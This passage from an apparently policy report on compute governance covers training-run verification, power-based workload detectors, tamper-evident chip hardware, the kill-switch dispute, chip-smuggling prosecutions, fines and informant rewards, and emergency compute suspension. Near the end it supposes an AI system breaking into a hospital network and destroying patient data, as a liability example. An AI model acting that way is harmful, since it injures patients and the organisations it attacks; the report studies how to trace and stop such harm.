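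2. The developer keeps a record of the data, settings and intermediate weights.
3. An inspector selects some chips and retrieves their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which training run each fingerprint came from.
5. The inspector repeats parts of that run to check that they produce the recorded weights.

The method also depends on monitoring the chip supply, because an inspector can't select a chip that nobody knows about.

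Random sampling works here as it does for missing chips. If a developer falsifies 10% of its record, an inspector who repeats 30 of 1,000 equal segments has a 96% chance of including at least one that was falsified. Repeating them would cost 3% as much as the original computation, which is still $3 million for a $100 million training run.

Repeated calculations rarely match exactly, because chips can round numbers differently or add them in a different order. *OVIG* (2026) therefore compares the adjustments to the weights during training and accepts small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also allows for small differences when it repeats blocks of a computation inside a secure part of a processor. A very strict tolerance would cause honest developers to be wrongly accused, while a loose one could let real changes go undetected.

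The developer also has to protect its model while the inspector tests the record. Shavit suggests running the tests on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could make this cluster unnecessary, because it shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data. But *OVIG* describes current proof systems as costly and hard to scale to routine training of large models.

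*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working prototype of a simpler system that produces a signed record of each training job. Anyone checking the record can detect later changes to it or to the finished model. The prototype currently handles only classification and prediction tasks on tables and images, so it is far from being able to verify a frontier language model.

Accurate records of permitted work also don't rule out other work. An operator that wants to show it did nothing else has to account for all its computing capacity, including idle time. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the records cover 6.5 million, the missing 0.7 million would be a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

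### Checking from outside the chip

Some methods don't require trusting the chip, so they also work for chips that people have already bought. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record all data entering and leaving a cluster for later verification. The design is still schematic.

Measurements of electric current have produced more test results. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He trained a detector only on recordings of permitted use, when the chip was either running a finished model or idle. The detector then flagged anything that looked different.

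The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, even when Kimpson used one of five methods to disguise it. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day, although the rate is very uncertain because it is based on one alarm. As with missed location checks, inspectors could look for groups of chips that raise alarms together. Kimpson's experiment can't show how well this would work, because it used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters.

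The detector also depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. If the recordings leave out some permitted activity, the detector usually raises obvious false alarms. If the operator corrupts them, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors can run a known training job to see whether the detector flags it, but Kimpson found that this test doesn't expose every kind of corruption.

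Kimpson also describes two other 2026 studies, which trained their detectors on examples of permitted and forbidden work. These detectors identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy in ordinary conditions, but detection fell as low as 43% against one disguise that the detector hadn't seen. Kimpson's approach looks more promising because inspectors don't have to predict every disguise. But he didn't test his detector against an operator who studied it and adapted to it, as a determined one would.

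All three studies looked for training on chips that were supposed to be used for something else. They didn't test whether a declared training run stayed below a compute threshold. To check that, inspectors would still need a record like Shavit's.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), combines several of these functions in one device. Petrie and colleagues developed it in a study commissioned by ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research.

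A FlexHEG has two main parts. A "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes between them. A sealed enclosure protects both processors and wipes their secret keys if it detects tampering. The owner could also choose a version that permanently disables the AI chip in response to tampering.

The guarantee processors issue signed receipts for the work the chips do. If three groups of chips contribute 3 × 10^24, 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 operations to a model, their processors can combine the receipts and report only that the total was below 10^25. The regulator can then confirm that the developer obeyed the limit without learning the exact total, the data or the design of the model.

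A FlexHEG could also block a training run that exceeded a limit. It could require a safety test during training and stop the run if the model failed. The rules could change over time because the guarantee processor would accept software updates. It might require an update every three months and stop the chip if the owner didn't install it.

Even a perfectly engineered chip couldn't determine whether someone searching for software vulnerabilities wants to repair or exploit them. It also couldn't check a vague rule such as "train only safe models". Petrie and colleagues originally hoped that devices could enforce rules without revealing their locations to any authority, but now expect early versions to need occasional inspections and a registry.

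Engineers could introduce FlexHEGs in stages. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers changes to the chip itself, hardware added to existing chips, and firmware or software changes. An early version might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor, with ordinary locks, seals and cameras for physical security. This could reveal practical problems before anyone relied on the system for something important.

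No one has yet measured the overhead of FlexHEGs. All data has to pass through the guarantee processor, which could slow the AI chip down, but Ansari found no published work on how much. The 0.5% estimate for security blocks covers only transistors and comes from a different design. Buyers would also care about lost speed, repairs and the risk that a faulty seal wipes a working machine.

### How ready the mechanisms are

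Ansari uses a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that the remaining work is engineering rather than basic research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without a working prototype. "Speculative" ideas have no clear path to implementation.

The table combines these ratings with the time at which each mechanism acts.

| Mechanism | Built in before sale | During use | After a breach | Ansari's rating |
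|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | Counter and signature check | Stops or slows the chip when the allowance ends | The authority refuses to renew it | Requires R&D |
| Link limit on the chip | Slow connections outside an approved group | Limits every exchange of data | Usually nothing further | Speculative |
| Approval by several parties | The approvers' public keys | Blocks a large run until enough parties sign | The parties refuse the next run | Speculative |
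| Training record | Firmware that saves snapshots | Records the training | Inspectors use the record as evidence | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Guarantee processor and enclosure | Records work and may block it | Tampering wipes keys and may disable the chip | Requires R&D |
| Recognising workloads from power and network use | Nothing | Warns inspectors | The warning may lead to an inspection | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates; otherwise near-term |

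Manufacturers or operators could add some firmware functions after the chips are sold. Limits on connections outside the chip, such as a cap on the size of a data centre's network, are also closer to ready than limits inside it, and Ansari rates them as near-term.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals. Five include restrictions on the connections between chips and only three include offline licensing, but how popular a measure is tells us little about how ready it is to use.

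The H100 chip already has some of the necessary features: counters for its operations, a secret key installed at manufacture and a protected mode that can prove which software is running. But engineers designed the counters to find faults, and cloud providers use the protected mode mainly to keep customers' data private. According to Ansari, this mode didn't yet work across several chips in April 2026, so it couldn't verify a training run that used thousands.

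Ansari cites an estimate that governance hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If work began in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then, developers' training methods may have changed considerably.

Ansari also worries that chip production will become less concentrated before the hardware is ready, since governments can most easily impose a design when only a few factories can make the chips. TSMC's rising market share suggests that this isn't happening quickly worldwide. But the US government can't require Huawei to put American controls in its chips, so China could keep a supply of unrestricted ones.

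### Hardware that reveals tampering

The owner of a chip can keep it for years and has time to look for weaknesses. Ansari therefore argues that designers should specify which adversary they want to resist, and describes three:

- **Commercial companies** want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They would mostly look for flaws in software or in how the system recognises different kinds of work.
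- **Well-funded non-state groups** might also attack selected chips physically, particularly in countries where officials don't interfere.
- **States** have specialised laboratories that could probably defeat the protections on individual chips. They might also compromise a whole production run by interfering with a supplier.

Even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari concludes that the hardware should make cheating cost companies and non-state groups more than obeying the rules, and should leave evidence if a state tampers with a chip, but doesn't have to make tampering impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly monitors nuclear material with seals and cameras that reveal interference but can't physically prevent it.

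This is a sensible standard where inspectors can visit. It's much weaker for smuggled chips, because American officials can't see a broken seal in a secret Chinese data centre. To stop people from using diverted chips, the hardware has to resist attack for long enough to make the chips a poor purchase. A licence that expires after a month might achieve that against an ordinary reseller, even if a national laboratory could eventually get around it.

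Inspectors would need another method to find flaws that a supplier introduced, because an intact seal doesn't show what was inside the device when it left the factory. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the designs and taking random devices apart to see whether they match.

### The dispute over kill switches

A kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely. An operating licence can have the same effect, since the issuing authority can let it expire. Opponents of kill switches therefore usually oppose licences too.

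The dispute became public in the summer of 2025. According to PC Gamer, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia after the United States lifted restrictions on sales of the H20, and asked it to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, a hidden way around a device's normal security. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator alleged the chip had a backdoor that someone could use as a remote kill switch, and demanded documents about it.

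In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips contain any of these, and rejected proposals to add such controls in future. American politicians were discussing new requirements for chips at the time. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, left open the possibility of kill switches later, according to a press report reproduced in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had also confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips, though he mentioned only location tracking, according to Taipei Times (2025).

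#### Security

Reber mainly objects that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Hackers who gained control of it could disable chips that other people depend on, and he points out that Nvidia's processors are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres. He cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with access for officials. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users trusted it less because the government had access.

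Supporters can answer part of this criticism. Most proposals concern data-centre AI chips, so a law could leave out the processors in scanners and radar. An operating licence that buyers know about also isn't a secret backdoor, and outside experts could examine an open design, whereas the Clipper Chip's encryption method was secret. In a FlexHEG, the tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

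The licensing system itself could still fail. Thieves who stole the signing key could issue licences for diverted chips, and a software update that wrongly rejected valid licences could stop thousands of lawful data centres at once. Longer allowances and several independent signatures would reduce these risks, but each would make the system less effective or harder to run.

#### Abuse by whoever holds the keys

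A government with the power to license chips could use it to punish a political opponent or win a trade dispute. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse" and suggest several safeguards:

- The device could only verify what its owner had done, without being able to block anything.
- Owners could voluntarily commit their chips to a rule for a fixed period.
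- Several governments could have to approve each new rule.
- A permanent set of basic rights could allow small clusters and approved tasks to keep running without a licence.

Using chips only to verify how they are used seems the safest place to start. A regulator could still fine a company or cut off its supply of new chips, but a court could review the decision before the company lost access to the chips it already had. This wouldn't work against smugglers, because they would never report to the regulator.

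Making rights permanent prevents anyone from fixing mistakes in them, but letting officials change them requires owners to trust those officials. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early devices could restrict future updates, or that the people in charge would choose to limit their own power.

#### Lost foreign sales

Nvidia also warns that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". China's questions about the H20 partly support this concern, because the suspicion of a switch caused trouble for a chip that Nvidia said didn't have one. But Chinese buyers already face tight limits on the best American chips, so most of the additional lost sales would probably be in other countries, whose governments might not want their hospitals or armed forces to depend on licences from Washington.

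Petrie and colleagues think secure hardware could also create sales by making the US government more willing to export to countries where it now fears theft or diversion. This is plausible for a buyer in Malaysia who might otherwise get no chips. Secure hardware is less likely to attract a buyer in Germany, who can already get chips without the extra control. The effect on total sales is uncertain and would depend on how many buyers had a good alternative.

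Nvidia's position has changed on tracking chips but not on disabling them. In 2025 it contrasted hardware kill switches with optional software under the user's control. A year later it said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software would help officials detect diverted chips but wouldn't disable them.

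### Representative Foster's licensing proposal

The Chip Security Act has the same limitation. In November 2026, Foster announced that he would introduce a stricter bill the following year, intended to remove that limitation. According to Infobae, it would require each advanced processor to verify its operating licence before connecting. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a similar bill, which would stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence.

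Foster's proposal differs from another plan also called a "kill switch". A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down AI models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026). A company could obey such an order with ordinary software, whereas Foster's licence would act on the chip, whichever model it was running.

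How much Foster's bill could achieve would depend on details such as how often chips' licences are checked. A licence checked only when a chip first connects would do little if officials discovered a month later that the chip had been diverted, so chips would have to renew their licences regularly. If a million chips renewed monthly, software would have to issue nearly all the licences automatically, while officials decided which owners to refuse and heard appeals.

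The bill would also need a realistic starting date. Ansari thinks existing security features could support simple licence checks fairly soon, but protection against a state with physical access to the chips needs more research. Congress could begin with firmware checks on new exports and require stronger hardware later. If the deadline came before secure chips were ready, the Commerce Department would have to either block sales or accept a check it knew was weak.

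## Responding to violations and harm

Without a licence check inside the chip, officials have to treat diversion much like any other smuggling. They detect it, work out who was responsible, stop it, punish the offenders and repair what damage they can. An investigation into harm done by an AI system follows the same five steps. All of them come after the event (ex post), but each relies on records made earlier.

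| Step | What investigators need to know | Records that must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether chips are missing or a system has done harm | Deliveries, chip identities and location checks; network logs |
| Attribution | Who controlled the chips | Orders, ownership records and end-user statements; for rented chips, which customer had which machines |
| Stopping the activity | What to cut off, and who else depends on it | The customer's accounts, machines, suppliers and open orders |
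| Penalty | Which rule someone broke, and what they earned | Licences, invoices and signed statements |
| Repair | Who was hurt, and what is still in use | Chip identities, copies of the model and usage logs |

### Detection and the dummy servers

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a sales manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Supermicro isn't a defendant and says it was a victim. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three men had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers, with false papers naming that company as the end user. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

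Supermicro's compliance staff audited the buyer's stock in August, about three months too late to catch those servers. Prosecutors say the defendants had set out thousands of non-working copies of the machines. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras filmed the broker and an associate allegedly using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and move them onto the copies.

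The labels mattered only because records showed which servers the buyer should have had. But anyone can move a label. If the inspectors had sent each server a random number to sign with its chips' secret keys, the dummies could not have signed it, because they had no working chips.

Records about the customer can expose a smuggler sooner. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced charges in Florida against four people accused of conspiring to export Nvidia processors to China. Prosecutors say two of them used a Tampa "realty" company that did no property business and sent processors to front companies in Malaysia and Thailand (FOX 13 News, *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*). A supplier that compared the company's stated business with its orders would have had good reason to ask questions.

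The Florida prosecutors describe four planned exports. According to The Edge Singapore, the first two took 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and law enforcement stopped the other two.

The Chip Security Act would require location checks and would also require chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion to officials, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

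### Attribution across borders

A gap in the records doesn't show who caused it. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that Swiftdata, a Singapore company, owns Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company under investigation for alleged smuggling, and that the same two people are the only listed officers of both. Company filings identify the directors but not who gives them instructions. They can still justify a closer look, since Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024.

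A signed end-user statement is more useful because it makes a missing server evidence that a particular person lied. Lying to a supplier can be a crime even in a country that doesn't enforce American export controls. Singapore, for example, says it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral controls but does act against fraud.

In a case unrelated to Megaspeed, Singapore has charged five people and six companies over servers that may contain restricted Nvidia chips. One company director faces 41 charges over 917 servers bought in 41 transactions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Prosecutors could count the transactions because the sales left invoices. They allege that his companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to a crime by the seller.

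### Megaspeed and the trade blacklist

The usual way to stop a suspected smuggler is to cut off its supplies. Nvidia did this to Megaspeed 17 months before the US government did. The United States opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the following month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026.

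Concern about alerting Megaspeed can't explain much of this delay, because American and Singaporean officials had already inspected the company in person in June 2025, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. Senators from both parties have demanded an explanation, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's handling of the case.

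The department listed six other companies at the same time, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed. Alibaba says that listing Apex was an error and that the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

It is unclear how much the listing will change. Suppliers now need a licence to send Megaspeed anything that US export law covers, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial. But the department left out a designation called Footnote 4, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls, argues that the listing will therefore have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips, most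 of which TSMC makes in Taiwan.

Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. That seems right, which leaves a gap mainly for weaker chips. The November 2026 rule already required a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore or Malaysia, but officials would have judged applications less strictly than they now will for Megaspeed.

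The listing also does not affect the chips Megaspeed already received. Malaysia is examining whether the company's subsidiary there re-exported any of them, though the prime minister says there is no evidence that they left the country. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips. The count would be more convincing if someone else used Nvidia's delivery records to choose which chips to examine.

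Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed by early November, according to International Business Times' *Megaspeed International*. The Justice Department now leads the criminal investigation.

### Suspending a customer's compute

A blacklisting works slowly because the target keeps its chips. A compute provider can act much faster against a customer who rents them. Suppose a provider learns that a model running on its machines is breaking into other companies' networks. It can respond in four steps:

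1. Cut the machines' connections to the outside, which stops the attack.
2. Block the customer's account so that nobody can start new jobs.
3. Copy the machines' memory and logs as evidence.
4. Shut the machines down.

Shutting down the machines first would also stop the attack, but it would erase whatever the model was holding in memory. The provider needs an up-to-date record of which machines the customer is using, or it may leave some of them running. It also needs to know who else depends on them. If the customer is a reseller, blocking its whole account could cut off hundreds of businesses that have done nothing wrong.

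The provider can shut down only its own machines. A developer that owns its chips, or has copied the model to another provider, can keep running the model. Officials would then need the developer's records to find the other copies.

A provider's contract usually lets it suspend customers for illegal or harmful use. A court can also order a suspension in a lawsuit, but a regulator can order one only if the legislature has given it that power. The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but the order goes to the developer, not to the company that rents out the chips. The bipartisan US bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns of the most expensive models.

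Cloud providers may be too slow to suspend a customer, because a suspension costs them revenue and might lead to a lawsuit. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop AI models and could gain from shutting down a competitor, so they might act too readily. It makes sense to let a provider act alone for a few days in an emergency and to require an outside decision after that.

Sastry and colleagues recommend that controls on compute come with limits on what officials may do and procedures that protect the people affected. For a suspension, the main safeguards would be notice, appeal and a narrow scope:

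- **Notice:** warning an attacker in advance would defeat the purpose, but the provider could give written reasons within 24 hours.
- **Appeal:** the suspension could end after 72 hours unless a judge or independent tribunal extended it.
- **Narrow scope:** the order could name one model, account or network connection instead of everything the customer runs.

Suspending a customer by mistake would be expensive. If 10,000 H100 chips rent for $2.50 an hour each, a 72-hour suspension wastes $1.8 million of computing time, and the customer's lost business could cost much more. A law could compensate customers for mistaken suspensions and protect providers that acted in good faith. Without that protection, a provider might delay stopping an attack while its lawyers reviewed the contract.

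### Sentences and fines so far

The American prosecutions have produced few final outcomes. In the Supermicro case, the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment dates the start of the scheme to about October 2023. The first sentence, Sun's, is due on 8 September 2027, nearly four years later.

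The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges. His trial was due to start on 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the trial is moving to March 2027, but this is unconfirmed. The sales manager hadn't appeared in court by late November, according to Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*.

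Conspiring to break the export-control law carries up to 20 years in prison, but judges can impose far less. In June 2026, a court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips, according to Clough (2026) in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*.

More prosecutions are under way. In October 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of the owner of a Californian computer company, whom they accuse of smuggling over $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024 (Tom's Hardware, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). In Georgia, prosecutors have charged three people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips to ship through Thailand (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle*).

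The Bureau of Industry and Security can also impose fines itself, without a criminal trial. The maximum for each violation is a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Its best-known fine is the $300 million that the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for supplying Huawei without licences. The drives were worth about $1.1 billion, and the bureau said the fine was more than twice Seagate's estimated profit on them.

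### How large a fine has to be

A fine of twice the profit sounds severe, but a company that cared only about its average profit would still break the law if it expected to get away with it more than half the time. Economists call such a company risk-neutral. If *G* is the gain from a shipment, *p* the chance of paying the fine and *F* the amount, the fine deters a risk-neutral smuggler when

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*.

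Suppose a diverted shipment earns $10 million and officials catch 5% of such shipments. The fine must then be at least $10 million ÷ 0.05 = $200 million. If officials catch twice as many, a fine of $100 million is enough.

The legal maximum limits what fines can achieve. A fine of twice the shipment's value is enough only if the profit is at most 2 × *p* times that value. The last column of this table shows that limit.

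| Share of shipments that lead to a fine | Fine needed to deter a $10 million gain | Largest profit margin that a fine of twice the shipment's value can deter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million | 10% |
| 10% | $100 million | 20% |
| 25% | $40 million | 50% |
| 50% | $20 million | 100% |

Deterrence depends on the share of smuggled shipments that lead to a fine, which is smaller than the share that investigators detect. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling. If they identified the culprit in half of those cases and collected a fine in 40% of the cases they solved, only 5% of smuggled shipments would lead to a payment. Better ownership records could therefore deter as much smuggling as more inspections.

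Delay weakens fines too. If money earns 10% a year, a fine imposed four years after the shipment must be about $293 million to have the same effect as a $200 million fine imposed at the time of the shipment.

The bureau has modest resources for making penalties more likely. Its budget for fiscal year 2024 was about $191 million, which covered all its work, including licensing and controls on many goods besides chips. The alleged purchases in the Supermicro case were worth thirteen times as much. In 2025, when the broker was allegedly preparing dummy servers for inspection, one export-control officer covered Southeast Asia.

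### Informants and companies that report themselves

Insiders who report violations can raise the chance of detection without an inspector in every country. Preparing thousands of dummy servers takes warehouse staff, drivers and suppliers, and any of them might report it for enough money.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants who provide original information 10% to 30% of the fines that officials collect as a result. For a $200 million fine, that is $20 million to $60 million. The bill would also forbid employers to fire or harass staff for making lawful reports. Government employees couldn't claim a reward for information they got through their official duties, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

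The bureau would have 120 days after the bill became law to open a secure website for reports. It would have to begin a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. With 500 open investigations, it would have to send about 6,000 updates a year. Fines would fund the programme, so it might have little money in its first years unless Congress provided some.

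The rewards also depend on officials collecting a fine, so an employee of a large server maker could become rich by reporting a violation, while someone who exposed a shell company with no assets might get nothing. The programme would probably work best against established companies, unless Congress also offered fixed payments for information that led to a seizure.

The Senate passed the bill in 2026, but it still appears to be waiting for a vote in the House. It wasn't among the twelve bills that the House planned to consider under a fast procedure on 30 November (Newsroom America, *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills*, 2026). That is weak evidence about its prospects, since the House can take it up on another day or by another procedure.

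Companies can also voluntarily report their own violations, which the bureau's penalty guidelines treat as a reason for leniency. Even in a serious case, disclosure limits the starting point for the fine to half the legal maximum. A risk-neutral company therefore has a clear reason to confess only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 50%.

Informant rewards could make companies more likely to disclose violations, because a manager who hides one has to trust everyone who knows about it not to report it. Disclosure is also more attractive to a company that made an honest mistake and wants to keep its reputation and licences. It reveals little deliberate smuggling, but it can show officials which rules honest exporters misunderstand.

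### Smugglers whom fines don't deter

The deterrence calculation assumes that the smuggler wants money and has enough to lose. A shell company with $1 million in assets can lose only that much, however large the penalty. At a 5% chance of discovery, it expects to lose $50,000 for a gain of $10 million, and even certain discovery wouldn't deter owners who had already moved the profit abroad.

Seizing shipments works better against shell companies, because somebody has already paid for the goods. Suppose chips cost $40 million and would sell for $50 million in China. If officials seize a share *s* of the shipments, the smuggler breaks even when

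(1 − *s*) × $10 million = *s* × $40 million.

That gives *s* = 20%, so seizing more than one in five shipments makes the trade unprofitable even if nobody pays a fine. If the Chinese buyer paid in advance, the buyer bears the loss instead and has a reason to stop ordering. In the Florida case, the exporters received about $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, according to Tom's Hardware.

Officials can also pursue people and companies with something to lose. The threat of prison can deter a broker whose company has no assets, provided that he lives or travels where police can arrest him. Penalties for carelessness can deter suppliers that want to stay in business. The threat of losing export licences would matter far more to Supermicro, which has annual sales of around $40 billion, than to a warehouse company that expects to disappear.

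A state that wants chips for its armed forces is harder to deter because it may value them at far more than their market price and can protect the people who obtain them. Fines on its suppliers can raise the price and slow deliveries, but they won't change its aim. Investigations still help by revealing the smuggling route, so that officials can refuse the next licence or blacklist the next front company.

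Some consequences are also irreversible. Ten thousand diverted H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform 10^26 operations, enough for a very large training run, in about ten months. By the time a court sentenced the smuggler, the chips' new owner could have finished that run and copied the model's weights. Recovering the chips would prevent further training on them but wouldn't remove the model.

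### Repair and evidence for victims

After chip smuggling, repairing the harm mostly means recovering the hardware or bringing it under supervision. A registry can mark missing chips so that honest buyers and repair companies recognise them. This probably helps little inside China, but it makes the chips harder to resell elsewhere.

Compute records can help people harmed by an AI system prove who owes them compensation. Suppose an AI system breaks into a hospital's network and destroys patient data. The hospital's logs record the time of the attack and the internet address it came from. The compute provider's logs could show which customer was using that address, and a fingerprint of the weights could identify the model.

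This evidence connects the attack to a customer and a model, but it doesn't prove that the developer was careless. The customer might have ignored the developer's instructions, or a thief might have been using the account. The hospital would also need the model's test results, the instructions it received and a record of any earlier warnings.

The outcome of such a case can depend on how long the provider keeps its logs. If the provider deletes them after 30 days and the hospital discovers the attack after 90, a court order cannot recover them. Keeping full records of every customer's activity for years would be intrusive and expensive. A rule could instead require providers to keep basic records of who used which machines for a year or two, and to preserve the detailed logs once someone reports an incident.

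Courts also need a way to deal with companies that withhold records. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If someone sues over an injury and the defendant doesn't comply with a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A developer is therefore better able to defend itself if it keeps good records than if it says they were lost.

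## Choosing a set of measures for a given goal

Governments need several measures at once because different measures serve different goals. Good records can help a hospital win its case against an AI developer, and export licences may make it harder for a foreign army to get chips, but neither measure helps with the other problem. Governments also have to choose measures with a goal in mind, because a measure that serves one goal can damage another.

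### A method for judging a package

A goal is more useful if it is precise enough for someone to check whether the chosen measures achieved it. "Safe AI" is too vague for that. "Nobody trains a model with more than 10^27 operations without inspectors knowing" might prove unrealistic, but people could tell whether it had been met.

Three questions then show what the package has to do:

1. What do officials have to see?
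2. Whom do they have to stop, and how would that person try to get around the rules?
3. What happens after a breach, and will it happen soon enough to matter?

Each candidate measure can then get a rating on six points:

- effect, meaning how much harder it makes the forbidden thing for the people in question 2
- readiness by the date when the goal needs it
- cost to officials and lawful users, including delay
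- legal authority, under a law that would survive a challenge in court
- side effects, including damage to other goals
- durability as chips, training methods and politics change

Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because a measure that no law permits, or that engineers can't build in time, fails however well it rates on the other criteria.

The jobs in a package also depend on each other. Suppose officials detect 80% of violations, identify the culprit in half of those cases, and respond in time in 90% of the cases they solve. They would deal with 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36% of violations. Adding a second, independent detector as good as the first would raise that to 43%, while improving identification from 50% to 75% would raise it to 54%. Extra money should usually go to the weakest job, even if the technology for another job is more interesting.

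### Goal 1: preventing catastrophes from models built at home

A government could adopt the American state laws' definition of catastrophe and aim to prevent any incident in which a domestic model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Officials would need to monitor large training runs, companies' internal use of models before release, and how well developers protect their weights. This is the easiest of the three goals because the actors they have to stop are mostly known, established companies. After a breach, someone must be able to cut off a model within hours.

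The ratings below are judgements for the United States.

| Measure | Effect | Readiness | Cost | Legal authority | Side effects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a large run | Low alone, but shows officials where to look | Ready | Low | No federal duty at present | Creates secrets worth stealing | Falls as methods improve |
| Licence to train, with inspection of security and test networks | High for known developers | Needs trained inspectors | High | Needs a new federal law | Delays developers and favours big ones | Falls as methods improve |
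| Providers rent large clusters only to licensed developers | High for renters, none for owners | Ready once licences exist | Low | Needs a new law | Rewards developers that own chips | Several years |
| Incident reports | Helps prevent a repeat | In force in California | Low | State laws | May expose weaknesses | High |
| Emergency suspension by the provider | Limits damage | Ready for rented chips | High if mistaken | Contracts | Providers may cut off competitors | High while developers rent |

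This set of measures relies mainly on the licence and its inspections, which apply before training. Officials use the compute threshold to decide which developers to inspect. The measures that apply afterwards are incident reports, suspension, and liability for accidents whose damages developers can afford to pay.

According to Ansari, domestic regulation can work with tools that exist or need only ordinary engineering, such as cloud providers' records, customer checks and software that recognises training. The lack of legal authority is a bigger obstacle. Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to demand reports from developers. The next president cancelled the order unilaterally. The state laws require reports but don't let anyone refuse permission to train, and Congress would have to create that power.

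Some models would still not be covered. Ansari describes how a developer could train a "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to produce a smaller model below the threshold. A rule about release would not apply to the teacher, but a licence requirement for training would, unless the teacher belonged to a company abroad.

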